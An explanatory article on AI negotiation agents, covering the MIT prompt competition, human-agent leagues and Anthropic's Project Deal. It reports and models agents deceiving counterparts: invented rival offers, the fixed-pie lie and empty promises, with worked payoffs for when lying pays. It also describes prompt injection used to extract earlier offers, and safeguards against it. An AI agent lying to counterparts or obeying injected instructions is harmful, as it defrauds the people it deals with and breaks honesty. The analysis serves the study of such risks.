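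Ben has no reason to complain, since he paid $15 less than he would have elsewhere, and he may even be pleased to have beaten a rival. In a satisfaction questionnaire straight after the sale, he could report only what he knew. The questionnaire in the MIT competition covered fairness and the relationship, so the answers could reflect an insult or a lie that the counterpart noticed. A lie that the counterpart believed could affect the answers only through the worse price, and even that would hardly have shown, because satisfaction varied so little among completed deals.

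The other measures would also have missed Ana's lie. The total gain is still $80, and a believable rival offer might even shorten the conversation and improve her efficiency score.

Lying still carries a risk, because Ana may not know Ben's alternative. If she claims an offer of $190, Ben will tell her to take it, and both will lose the sale. To see how this limits her, suppose that Ben's alternative is equally likely to be any price from $100 to $200. If it is higher than the offer that Ana claims to have, they settle halfway between the two figures. Otherwise, Ben leaves. When Ana exaggerates by *x* dollars, her average gain over all such buyers is:

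average gain = 25 + x/2 − 3x²/400

| Offer that Ana claims to have | Exaggeration | Sales completed | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (the truth) | $0 | 100% | $25.00 |
| $120 | $20 | 80% | $32.00 |
| $133 | $33 | 67% | $33.33 |
| $150 | $50 | 50% | $31.25 |
| $167 | $67 | 33% | $25.00 |
| $180 | $80 | 20% | $17.00 |

Her best lie is to claim an offer of about $133. She loses a third of her sales but earns a third more on average than she would by telling the truth. Ben's average gain falls from $25 to about $11, so he loses more than she gains. If she claims an offer above about $167, she earns less than she would by telling the truth. An agent told to inflate everything could therefore do badly in a tournament where a moderate liar would do well, which is another reason not to generalise from The Art of the Deal.

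In the chair sale, sellers often did not have to guess the most a buyer would pay, because the buyers in all six published negotiations volunteered the store's price of $120. A seller could then have claimed a rival offer of $110 with little risk of pricing the buyer out. Settling halfway between $110 and $120 would have gained the seller $75, compared with $40 for settling halfway between the two sides' true alternatives.

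Agents in the tournament also had little chance of catching a liar. Each agent saw only its own instructions and the messages in the conversation, so it could not check a claim by telephoning a rival buyer or asking to see an offer in writing. It also had no record of earlier negotiations, and the organisers hid the agents' nicknames from one another, so it could not tell whether its counterpart had lied before.

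Even imperfect checks would reduce the expected gain from lying. In the earlier sale, Ana knows that Ben's alternative is $180 and claims to have an offer of $150. If Ben discovers the lie with probability *v* and then leaves, Ana's expected gain is (1 − *v*) × $65. This exceeds the $40 she would gain by being honest only if *v* is below about 38%. Repeated dealing would give her another reason to be careful.

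Two of the false claims that Pungas describes in his account for Pactum fit this reasoning. Agents could check the claim about an earlier good offer against the conversation, and it failed, whereas the claim about the lost paper, which they could not check, often worked. He gives no numbers, so this is only suggestive.

Contract negotiations offer more opportunities to lie and another way for a lie to backfire. Suppose delivering the bicycle would cost Ana $10 and is worth $40 to Ben. If both are honest and split the difference, he pays her $25 for delivery and each gains $15. If she says delivery would cost her $30, he pays $35 and her gain rises to $25. But if she says $45, he declines, and they lose a combined gain of $30. They may still agree on the sale of the bicycle itself, so they might not notice the loss.

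The competition's score for value creation could have revealed lies about priorities, because deals that missed good trades would have scored lower. Completed contracts differed little in total value, so if agents told such lies, they seldom reduced that value by much.

### Counting false statements in the transcripts

The organisers have data that could answer this question much better. Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release the transcripts, prompts, results and analysis code once a journal accepted their study. The study has since been published, but neither MIT Sloan's announcement nor Walsh's article about it mentions a data release, and it is unclear whether outsiders can now get the full set.

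The researchers also analyzed the agents' language, but none of the features their software measured, such as hedges and thanks, shows whether a statement was true. A seller's false claim about a rival offer could score the same as a true one.

A researcher would need both the transcript and the facts each agent received to count lies. For example, Mr. Nice Guy told its buyer that some unexpected expenses had come up. None of the other five sellers in the published negotiations mentions any, so the model may have made them up, but a researcher could confirm this only by checking the seller's instructions. What buyers said about their budgets would also have to be checked against their instructions.

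A *deceptive tactic* is a move meant to make the counterpart believe something false, but a language model's intentions are hard to establish. Some false statements are mistakes, as when NegoMate accepted an offer that the buyer had just lowered. A practical solution would be to count false statements that favour the agent separately from those that don't. If agents only made random errors, the two kinds should be about equally common.

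The count should also separate kinds of lies, because their risks differ. A lie about an agent's limit can prevent a deal that both sides wanted. A counterpart can often use its own instructions to refute a false claim about store prices, but an invented rival offer is almost impossible to check. Promises such as Mr. Nice Guy's free website would need their own category, because an agent gives up nothing by making a promise it won't have to keep in the tournament.

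People also bluff about budgets and final offers, so a human baseline would help in interpreting the numbers. *PieArena* contains over 25,000 transcripts from language-model agents and 167 negotiation sessions that its researchers recorded with people at a business school. A researcher who coded both groups by the same rules could see whether agents lie more often than people and whether they lie about different things.

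## Do other contests and experiments find the same?

Other studies only partly match the MIT competition's results. In a 2017 contest between programs and people, people liked a mild, fair program best, but a friendly program that lied and one that haggled aggressively earned the most points. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a market for its employees in which the choice of model affected prices but aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who wrote the agents' instructions, which models the agents ran on, and whether they negotiated with people or other agents.

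### Programs that bargain with people

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began in 2010. Its entrants write code instead of prompts, so they can set exactly how fast an agent concedes, whereas a prompt can only ask a model to concede slowly. In the main league, the programs bargain with one another. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* reports that since 2017 the organisers have added leagues for special problems, including one in which programs bargain with people.

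*Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) compared five entries with a simple baseline program called Pinocchio. Each program bargained with about 25 people, for up to ten minutes each. The organisers recruited these participants through an online marketplace for small tasks. The two sides divided four kinds of items. Both valued one kind most, but they differed over two others, so they had something to trade. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent and whether they would negotiate with it again. The organisers gave separate prizes for points and for likeability.

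LyingAgent scored the most points, averaging 9.64 more than the baseline. The runner-up, Agent Cena, averaged 6.86 more than the baseline, and the difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. Cena opened by demanding about 90% of the total value, made tough statements and displayed negative emotions. Its approach resembles that of The Art of the Deal, which did badly in the MIT competition.

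Cena's code made it concede. It lowered its demands slowly at first and faster in the last three minutes, and it tried to give people their most valuable item early. The Art of the Deal, by contrast, lowered its price only once in its published sale. Mell and colleagues do not report deal rates, so it is unclear whether people also tolerated more hostility than GPT-4o-mini did.

People liked all five entries less than Pinocchio, which made fair offers and showed only positive emotions. Agent Wotan came closest, scoring 1.18 points lower on a seven-point scale. People liked Wotan better the more messages it sent, while Cena's aggressive messages were associated with lower ratings. In the MIT chair sale, a prompt's warmth had almost no connection with satisfaction once the agents had reached a deal. People may react to tone more strongly than a language model does when it fills in a questionnaire.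 The evidence is weak, because a long exchange can also be a sign of a difficult negotiation.

### A lie that people did not hold against the liar

LyingAgent acted friendly while telling what negotiation scholars call the *fixed-pie lie*, pretending to want the same things as the person. For example, the two sides might be dividing six records, three lamps and three clocks. A record is worth 4 points to either side. A lamp is worth 3 points to the person and 1 to the agent, and a clock is worth 1 to the person and 3 to the agent. An honest pair could take three records each and give the person the lamps and the agent the clocks, for 21 points each.

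Now the agent claims that lamps are worth 3 points to it and clocks only 1. The same division would then appear to give it only 15 points, so it asks for a fourth record in return for giving up the lamps. The person ends up with 17 points and believes the agent has 19, when it really has 25.

In the contest, LyingAgent's successful lies led to splits of close to 70/30 that people thought were fair. Every other program tended to be liked less as its share of the points rose, while LyingAgent's likeability rose slightly, though the trend was not statistically significant. The MIT competition did not test how counterparts rate a liar they believe, but this result supports the argument that a satisfaction score can miss such a lie.

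LyingAgent had to know which items to pretend to want, so when it made many offers, it did much better if the person had already stated their preferences. Most of the other programs made little use of what people told them. Only 21 people faced LyingAgent, so these findings are weaker evidence than the MIT averages over hundreds of negotiations, though they do come from negotiations with real people.

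### Three negotiations with the same person

The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so they could not reward a favour or punish a trick. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) describes a second league that changed this by having ten programs and the baseline each play three seven-minute negotiations in a row with the same person. The organisers awarded prizes on points alone because they expected a disliked program to score worse in the later rounds.

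The winner, Equalist, averaged 89.7 points over the three rounds, compared with 77.0 for the field. Its code offered the person a very good deal in the first round in exchange for a very good deal for itself in the second, then bargained hard in the third.

| Round | Equalist | Average of all programs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Second | 36.1 | 26.7 |
| Third | about 29.1 | 25.9 |

Equalist lost almost nothing relative to the other agents by being generous, and it got a large favour in return. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand that they owe a favour but have trouble keeping track of its size.

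Equalist's toughness in the last round is the kind of final defection that Axelrod prevented in his second tournament by keeping the length of matches secret. The designers in this league knew there would be three rounds, and Equalist could be tough in the third because the person could not respond in a later one.

The best-liked program, Glinda, concentrated entirely on being friendly and conceding, and it did not win. Across all the programs, people tended to like a program less when its lead was larger and more when the deal's combined total was higher. When the two sides had found few good trades, a larger lead was not linked to lower likeability, though the article describes the relationship in such cases as positive in one place and absent in another. People may not have noticed they were losing, or may have minded less when there was no larger total to share.

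This limits how far the MIT result applies to long relationships. In the 2018 league, people repaid a concrete concession, and a pleasant manner alone was not enough to win.

### Anthropic's office market

Neither league used language models, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did, and its agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Anthropic used the answers to write a custom prompt for each person's agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then traded in the company's chat system without consulting the people they represented.

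Anthropic ran four copies of this market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

The same people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05. The same buyer bought the same broken bicycle for $65 from an Opus agent and for $38 from a Haiku agent. Anthropic cautions that its price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades.

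Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Aggressive instructions also had no clear effect on the chance of a sale or the prices buyers paid.

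Some employees asked for friendly agents instead, including one who wanted his colleagues to see him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic reports no separate test of friendly instructions, so Project Deal does not directly contradict the MIT result on warmth. The better comparison is with the MIT finding that dominance helped agents claim more in the chair sale.

### Why aggressive instructions seemed to matter so little

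Part of the answer is that Anthropic's estimate of the effect of aggressive instructions was imprecise. It estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more per item, but the published p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than $3 per item, which is more than Opus saved them. The model comparison was more precise because Anthropic could compare the same person's results with Opus in one market and Haiku in another. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so Anthropic had to compare different people to estimate the instructions' effect.

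The adjustment for asking prices also matters, because the MIT dominance scores included ambitious opening offers. Any better price that a high opening brought therefore counted as an effect of dominance in the MIT regression. Anthropic's analysis attributes that gain to the asking price and tests whether aggression has a further effect. The $6 gap might therefore partly reflect the kind of advantage that dominant agents had in the MIT chair sale, or it might mean only that the aggressive sellers owned more valuable things.

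Another explanation is that the MIT prompts varied more than Anthropic's. MIT's ranged from one line to several pages, while Anthropic's all came from the same short interview. Prompts can account for more of the variation in results when they differ more from each other.

Suppose that half of the agents run on Opus and half on Haiku, and that the Opus agents earn $2.50 more per sale. If half of the agents have good prompts and earn $1 more than those with poor prompts, the variance due to the model is 1.25² ≈ 1.56 and the variance due to the prompts is 0.5² = 0.25, so prompts account for 14% of the systematic differences. If agents with good prompts earn $10 more, the variance due to the prompts is 25 and their share rises to 94%, although the gap between the models is the same. In a tournament where all the agents run on one model, the share is 100% because the model doesn't vary.

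The MIT results therefore could not show that prompts matter more than models. Project Deal found only that differences in requested bargaining style, after a short interview, had no clear effect alongside a large difference between the models, which is not enough to show that prompts hardly matter.

A failed negotiation in Project Deal also did not have to mean a lost sale, because the seller could wait for another buyer. The main benefit of warmth in the MIT competition was fewer impasses, and that benefit should be smaller when an agent has other people to trade with.

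Poor instruction-following is a less likely explanation. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent stayed in character through its sales and while negotiating the price of a bicycle down from $75 to $65. But a model can follow an instruction about style without changing how much it concedes, which may be why style had so little effect on prices.

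### People who write their own prompts

Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* (2025) is closer to the MIT competition. The researchers had people write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents and compared the agents' results with those of people who bargained directly in the same setting. The negotiations were over cars, according to notes for a talk on the study.

The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than people's, even though a shared model could have smoothed out differences between shy and bold buyers. When the researchers matched agents with different counterparts, results differed systematically depending on who had written the instructions. Who wrote them mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more.

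This supports the basic premise of the MIT competition, that prompts can produce lasting differences between agents. The study also found that people's individual characteristics predicted how well they could instruct an agent to pursue their goals, an ability its abstract calls "machine fluency" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

The talk notes describe prompts that set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, as bad, and prompts with a rich set of instructions as good. A limit specifies which deals an agent should refuse, but not how to get a good one. The prompt for NegoMate, the MIT winner, also set a limit, but it included goals, arguments and a plan for concessions as well.

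Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this study. A likely reason is that the employees' agents got their prompts through an interview with Claude. A person who would have written a poor prompt only had to answer questions, which would have removed much of the variation in machine fluency. Anthropic did not test this explanation. A future experiment could test it directly by letting half of the participants write their own prompts and comparing the spread of results in the two halves.

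### Contests between models

Several other projects vary the model, which the MIT organisers kept fixed. In the research that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than buyers whose agents were as capable as the sellers'. In Project Deal, the disadvantage for Haiku buyers was about 12% of the average price. The difference might be because used goods, such as a broken bicycle, have no list price to guide either agent, which leaves more room for skill, but the models and methods also differed.

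*PieArena*, in which language models compete on business-school cases, covers a wider range of models. Its researchers screened 326 chat models to choose which ones to test. All the models play the same cases against one another, so the rankings mainly reflect the models and the software around them.

A Yale analysis from late 2026 uses the same kind of comparison, with 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats the university's description of the results as "some of the clearest answers yet" to which model wins and why. Yale did not name the models or the winner in its announcement, so the results can't yet be used to measure the model effect. If the negotiations were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs of different models, each pair would have negotiated 1,500 times, enough to detect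 fairly small differences.

Contests can also test designs that go beyond a single prompt. Teams at the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, submitted language agents for *mixed-motive* scenarios, in which the participants' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. These scenarios included haggling. The title of the account by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, indicates that the contest concerned how well agents generalise, meaning how they cope with situations they were not built for. The MIT organisers tested generalisation more narrowly, with new items to sell and a contract that nobody had practised.

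*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts coded and language-model negotiators in the same tournament. This can show whether a good prompt beats a good algorithm, which was not possible in ANAC's coded leagues or the MIT competition. MIT Sloan calls the 2025 contest MIT's "inaugural" AI negotiation competition. If a later edition ran the same prompts on a second model, it would show how much the original ranking depended on GPT-4o-mini.

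### Does the opening offer decide the result?

Some experiments suggest that opening offers matter more than how well either side understands the other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents negotiating over several issues. Agents given information about what their counterpart wanted described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they did not reliably get better results.

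The agents often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for something valuable in return. In the bicycle example, Ana's agent would learn that Ben needed delivery and offer it without raising the price. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each issue.

The researchers then required agents to state, before each offer, what they wanted in exchange for a concession. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient, so designers cannot assume that a planning instruction will produce better trades. Similarly, warm agents in the MIT contracts asked more questions but did not complete more valuable deals.

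*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a similar link between first and final offers in simulated supply contracts. When the buyer made the first offer, its proposed payment correlated strongly with the final payment, and its proposed quantity correlated moderately with the final quantity. The correlations were weaker when the seller made the first offer.

Such a correlation can exaggerate the effect of an opening offer. The buyers had private information, and their opening offers varied with their situations. A buyer that could afford to pay more might open higher and settle higher even if the opening had no influence. The seller did not know the buyer's situation, so its opening reflected that situation less. Among buyers of the same type, however, the seller's opening was more closely related to the final terms than across all buyers, which suggests that the opening had some effect of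 its own.

Language models' opening offers may also depend little on their bargaining position. Shah and colleagues tested models in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted smoothly to the situation, but the models tended to anchor at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their bargaining power. A prompt that tells an agent when to open high and when to open modestly could therefore lead it to adjust in a way that it doesn't by default.

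Therapist 2.0 and NegoMate both did well with opposite instructions about how to open, so the MIT prompts do not show that one opening is best. NegoMate's rule of letting the counterpart name the first price might have cost it money against a counterpart that opened low and kept its alternatives private.

### How much prompt, model and opening offer matter

The available estimates come from different bargaining problems, so the table gives a sense of scale and not a ranking.

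| Source | What differed | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, chair sale | The designer's prompt | $4.59 between an average agent and one a standard deviation better (17% of average value claimed) |
| Anthropic, sellers | Opus instead of Haiku | $2.68 more per item (13% of the average price) |
| Anthropic, buyers | Opus instead of Haiku | $2.45 less per item (12% of the average price) |
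| Anthropic, buyers | Aggressive instructions | $0.56 more per item, not statistically significant (3% of the average price) |
| Stanford HAI, buyers | A weaker agent than the seller's | About 2% more |

The percentages can mislead because they have different bases. In the chair sale, $4.59 is about 6% of the $80 that the agents could divide. If the buyer and seller of a $20 item in Project Deal had $10 to divide, an Opus seller's $2.68 advantage would be 27% of it. By that measure, the model effect is much larger than the prompt effect, although the first column of percentages, for dollars claimed, suggests the opposite. The MIT figure also includes failed negotiations, while Anthropic's price figures cover only completed sales.

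Both the MIT competition and *Agentic Interactions* found that when all the agents run on one model and people write very different prompts, differences between the prompts can explain why some agents do better than others. The evidence suggests that the model is a more reliable predictor of performance when the models differ widely in ability and the prompts come from a common process. No study here gives every prompt to every model, as a direct comparison would require.

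The opening offer is harder to treat as a separate cause, because both the prompt and the model affect it. In Project Deal, for example, the Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. The Haiku agent asked $40, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. The asking prices differed by $20 and the final prices by $30, so much of the stronger model's advantage may already have been present in its first message.

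## What carries over to agents that make real deals?

The agents in the MIT competition met as strangers and bargained once, and nobody had to deliver what they promised. Companies often deal with the same suppliers again, can check some of what they are told, and have to carry out the contracts they sign. These differences should make exploitation and empty promises less profitable, but they give less protection against lies that nobody can check. There is little direct evidence on this, so most predictions about real deals are inferences.

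### Repeated dealing and reputation

*Personality engineering with AI agents* cites a study of people in which satisfaction with one negotiation predicted better economic results in the next. It also cites a later study in which satisfaction could lead to excessive pride and worse performance next time. Neither finding shows that people retaliate against a negotiator who exploited or deceived them. The paper leaves open the related question of whether a dominant agent's early gains disappear as its counterparts become resentful.

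Retaliation is therefore an inference, but a simple model shows when it would matter. Suppose a seller can take the whole $80 in each chair sale, as Inject+Voss did from Joe's Negotiator, or split it evenly and earn $40. After each exploitative sale, the buyer discovers the trick with probability *d* and never returns. Otherwise, the relationship is as likely to continue as it would be with a fair seller. If a fair seller can expect *N* sales to this buyer, fairness pays better when:

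N > 1 + 1/d

If the buyer always discovers the trick, the seller earns more by dealing fairly when it can expect more than two sales. The threshold rises to three sales if the buyer discovers the trick half the time, and to 11 if the buyer discovers it one time in ten. Repeated dealing therefore discourages obvious exploitation much more than it discourages a lie that is hard to detect.

*Personality engineering with AI agents* describes an AI agent's ability to start each negotiation unaffected by the last as an advantage for experiments. In business, the same trick could work repeatedly on an agent that doesn't remember past negotiations, unless its owner kept records and changed its prompt.

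Reputation also depends on knowing who the counterpart is, since an agent that can return under a new name has little to lose from a bad reputation. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, lists identity and accountability among the things a working economy of agents still needs.

Warm agents should benefit from repeated negotiations if satisfied counterparts come back. How much they benefit is uncertain, because a counterpart that remembers an agent's concessions may demand the same ones next time.

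### Checkable claims and binding contracts

If buyers can ask to see a rival offer in writing, invented offers should become less profitable, and honest sellers benefit too. Suppose Ana has a real $150 offer for her bicycle, and Ben could buy a similar one for $180. If Ben thinks she is bluffing and refuses to pay more than $140, she sells to the other buyer, and Ana and Ben lose the $30 gain they could have shared. Seeing the offer in writing could persuade Ben to beat it.

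Nobody can produce a document showing the lowest price they would accept, so Therapist 2.0's false claim that $125 was too low would be as hard to disprove in a real sale as it was in the tournament. If agents' claims were checked, they would probably lie less about outside facts and more about their budgets and limits.

Binding contracts should hurt agents such as Mr. Nice Guy, which could offer free extras in the tournament without paying for them. Careless wording could also cost money. NegoMate once mistakenly accepted an offer that the buyer had already lowered. The mistake did no harm in the tournament, but in a real sale the two sides could have argued about whether they had a contract.

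A very one-sided contract may also fail later. A buyer who takes $70 of the $80 available leaves the supplier with $10, and the supplier may then deliver badly. If half of such contracts fail and bring the buyer nothing, the buyer averages $35, less than the $40 from an even split that the supplier honours. The one-sided contract pays better only if it succeeds more than 57% of the time. Poor terms will lead to poor delivery more often in some industries than in others, and the tournament provides no evidence of how often.

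### Human counterparts

In a separate part of the MIT competition, people negotiated with the designers' agents. Some had entered agents themselves, and the organisers recruited others through LinkedIn and email. Anyone who completed at least five negotiations could win a prize for their average performance. After each negotiation, participants filled in the satisfaction questionnaire and could then negotiate with a different agent.

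When the first version of the study came out, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, about six each, and the organisers were still collecting data. They do not appear to have published final results. The fuller version by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only negotiations between AI agents, and neither MIT Sloan's announcement of the final article nor Walsh's account of it mentions results from the human part.

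The early data could not have produced a useful ranking. With about eight negotiations per agent, the measured deal rate of an agent that reaches a deal in 68% of negotiations in the long run would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. In the chair sale, the agents' true rates differed from the average by only about 9 points.

The organisers would have needed about 20,000 negotiations to reach their target of 100 for each of roughly 200 agents. The 1,550 they had would have been enough to reach that target for 15 agents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* similarly recommends using large experiments between AI agents to map the possibilities and smaller samples of people to show where the results differ.

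The best evidence on how people react to warmth comes from the preliminary results of "Smooth-Talking Bots", in the Program on Negotiation's summit abstracts. Prompting a chatbot to be warm made people more satisfied but worsened its economic results, while prompting it to be dominant did the reverse. A chatbot prompted to be warm and dominant did better than an unprompted one on both measures.

This supports combining the two traits, as Therapist 2.0's designer did. It also suggests that an agent relying on warmth alone may lose money when it negotiates with people, although warmth raised average results in the competition by preventing impasses.

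Studies of bargaining between people also give conflicting results about warmth. *Personality engineering with AI agents* contrasts the finding that a warm style backfires in price bargaining with an experiment in which displays of positive emotion closed more deals and won more concessions. It also cites an experiment in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. A hostile agent might therefore win concessions from a supplier that badly needs the contract but not from one with other customers.

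The same paper describes experiments in which language-model agents reached deals more often than people did. If people walk away more readily, warmth is more useful with them because it helps prevent an impasse. But if they also take advantage of a friendly agent, a warm agent gives up more on each deal. The evidence does not show which effect is larger.

Prompt injection should be much less effective against people, though a plain request could still work. Someone asked to repeat their last offers might reveal too much, particularly if they believe the excuse about a lost piece of paper.

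### Unequal models

Designers in the competition could practise against GPT-4o-mini, the model their opponents would use, so Pungas could learn what tricked it before the prize round. An agent in a real market may not know which model it faces, so an exploit tuned to one model should work less reliably at first. A negotiator that can try repeatedly could still find an exploit that works.

Differences in bargaining skill between models should matter more in real deals than in the tournament, where there were none. Anthropic's Project Deal showed that a stronger model can get better prices for the same person. A prompt that works well on one model may also have a different effect on another. *Personality engineering with AI agents* warns that how an agent expresses personality may depend on its underlying model, and calls for tests on several models.

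### Owners who care most about profit

The competition's overall ranking rewarded agents for satisfying their counterparts, but a company may value a counterpart's satisfaction only if it expects more business from them. A company that buys a used machine from a stranger, for example, has little reason to give up money to satisfy the stranger. This should push commercial agents towards claiming value.

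Experience may also push owners toward deceptive agents. Young, in an article for the British Psychological Society, describes research in which people who at first wanted their agent to negotiate fairly became willing to let it deceive after they had met tough negotiators. The researchers suggested programming agents to become more deceptive in tough negotiations, because users might otherwise reject them. Their suggestion is based on what would satisfy users and does not show that deceptive agents earn more.

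If companies copy whichever agent wins, the scoring rule determines which tactics spread. A ranking by value claimed would have favoured Inject+Voss, while the combined ranking favoured NegoMate. Law student Allison L. Brown wrote the winning prompt in the category for value created, according to the University of Georgia School of Law. Her design was apparently neither of these, since NegoMate ranked third for value created in the fuller study.

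Copying can change a whole market, as in the earlier example of hard and soft agents. Hard agents insist on $70 of the $80 available, so two of them never reach a deal. In a market of soft agents, the first company to switch to a hard agent earns $70 instead of $40, so others copy it. Copying stops when 75% of agents are hard, because both kinds then earn the same on average.

The table shows where copying would stop if an agent's score were its own gain plus some fraction of its counterpart's, for different values of that fraction.

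| Weight on the counterpart's gain | Hard agents | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 44% | $17.50 |
| 0.25 | 45% | 80% | $31.90 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 94% | $37.50 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | $40.00 |

When companies consider only their own profit, they earn less than half of what they would in a market of soft agents. A single company cannot prevent this by choosing a soft agent, because its agent would earn only $10 from each hard agent.

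This model counts the counterpart's actual gain, whereas the MIT ranking used the counterpart's reported satisfaction. A score based on satisfaction would discourage companies from copying openly exploitative agents, but friendly agents that lie, such as LyingAgent, could still spread.

A popular agent would also meet copies of itself, but the fuller results exclude those negotiations. NegoMate was instructed never to name a price first, so two copies might each wait for the other. Inject+Voss had a similar problem, because its prompt had it ask for offers but included no price to propose. Either agent could do worse as more companies adopted it.

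### What safeguards can and cannot stop

Most proposed safeguards protect an agent from manipulation and do little about lies that the agent tells.

| Safeguard | Manipulation of the agent | Lies told by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code that enforces limits | Blocks deals beyond the limit, but not poor deals within it | No effect |
| Treating the counterpart's messages as data | Makes hidden instructions less likely to work | No effect |
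| An intermediary with fixed rules | Removes pressure and most leaks | Removes invented stories, but not false bids |
| Logs open to audit | Can reveal it afterwards | Can reveal false statements of fact afterwards |

These are expectations based on how the safeguards work. Vaccaro and colleagues call for defences against prompt injection but don't report testing any, and the companies behind the two detailed proposals published no test results with them. A simple first test would be to rerun Inject+Voss against the other agents in the prize round, with and without each safeguard.

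In Pactum's account, Pungas proposes a hybrid system in which software checks the limits. That software could also require a formal offer before anything becomes binding, which would have prevented the confusion over NegoMate's mistaken acceptance.

A price limit alone would not have helped Joe's Negotiator, but a rule against raising an offer before the seller makes a counteroffer would have blocked its list of rising offers. The software could also hide the limit from the model so that the model can't reveal it, but the model would then have less information for planning its offers.

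The organisers' software passed on a counterpart's messages as "user" messages. A company can instead label them as outside text and tell its model not to follow instructions in them. The model may still follow them, since even newer models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. It may also comply with a request for a reminder of earlier offers, because the request looks like ordinary bargaining.

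A stricter version would pass only the price and terms from each message to the negotiating model. This would keep out injected instructions, but it would also keep out useful explanations. If Ben wrote that he needed the bicycle tonight, Ana's agent might never learn that he would pay for delivery.

In Cognizant's demonstration, a customer's agent books a hotel room through an intermediary called the "Arbiter", a conventional program with fixed rules. The customer sets the dates, the number of guests and a maximum price, and the hotel submits a sealed bid. The Arbiter determines whether a deal is possible, so neither agent can talk the other into a worse price. The customer must approve the deal separately before payment. The company calls the program a minimum viable implementation, not a complete solution.

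A buyer could still use the Arbiter's answers to search for the hotel's limit. If the limit lay within an $80 range, the buyer could find it to the nearest dollar in seven requests by halving the range each time, and could refuse to approve any deal until then. The demonstration restricts repeated requests for the same booking, but a buyer might get around this by changing the dates slightly or using several agents.

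A negotiator can also lie in a sealed bid. Suppose an intermediary sets the price halfway between Ana's stated minimum and Ben's stated maximum. If Ben tells the truth, Ana gains as much by overstating her minimum as she would in conversation by inventing a rival offer of the same amount.

The intermediary could remove that incentive by fixing the price in advance and asking each side only to accept or refuse. If the price is fixed at $140, neither side can improve it by lying. But if Ben would pay at most $130, he will refuse, and they will lose a deal that would have suited both at $115.

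An auditor can use a log to detect a lie only if it includes the agent's instructions and the facts its owner gave it, because the conversation alone may look honest. The log must also be stored where the owner cannot edit it. Even then, an auditor could show that a claimed rival offer never existed, but would find it harder to show what price the owner would have accepted.

Audits discourage lying only if the penalties are large enough. In the earlier example, Ana gained $25 by inventing a rival offer. If an auditor checks one sale in 20 and always catches the lie, the penalty has to exceed $500 to make lying unprofitable.

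A log can also help settle who was responsible. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can represent a negotiator, advise one or mediate between the parties, and its authority and the risks for accountability differ by role. If an AI adviser invents a rival offer, a person still decides whether to repeat it, but an agent bargaining alone can send the lie before anyone sees it. The log may then show that the agent's owner never asked it to lie.
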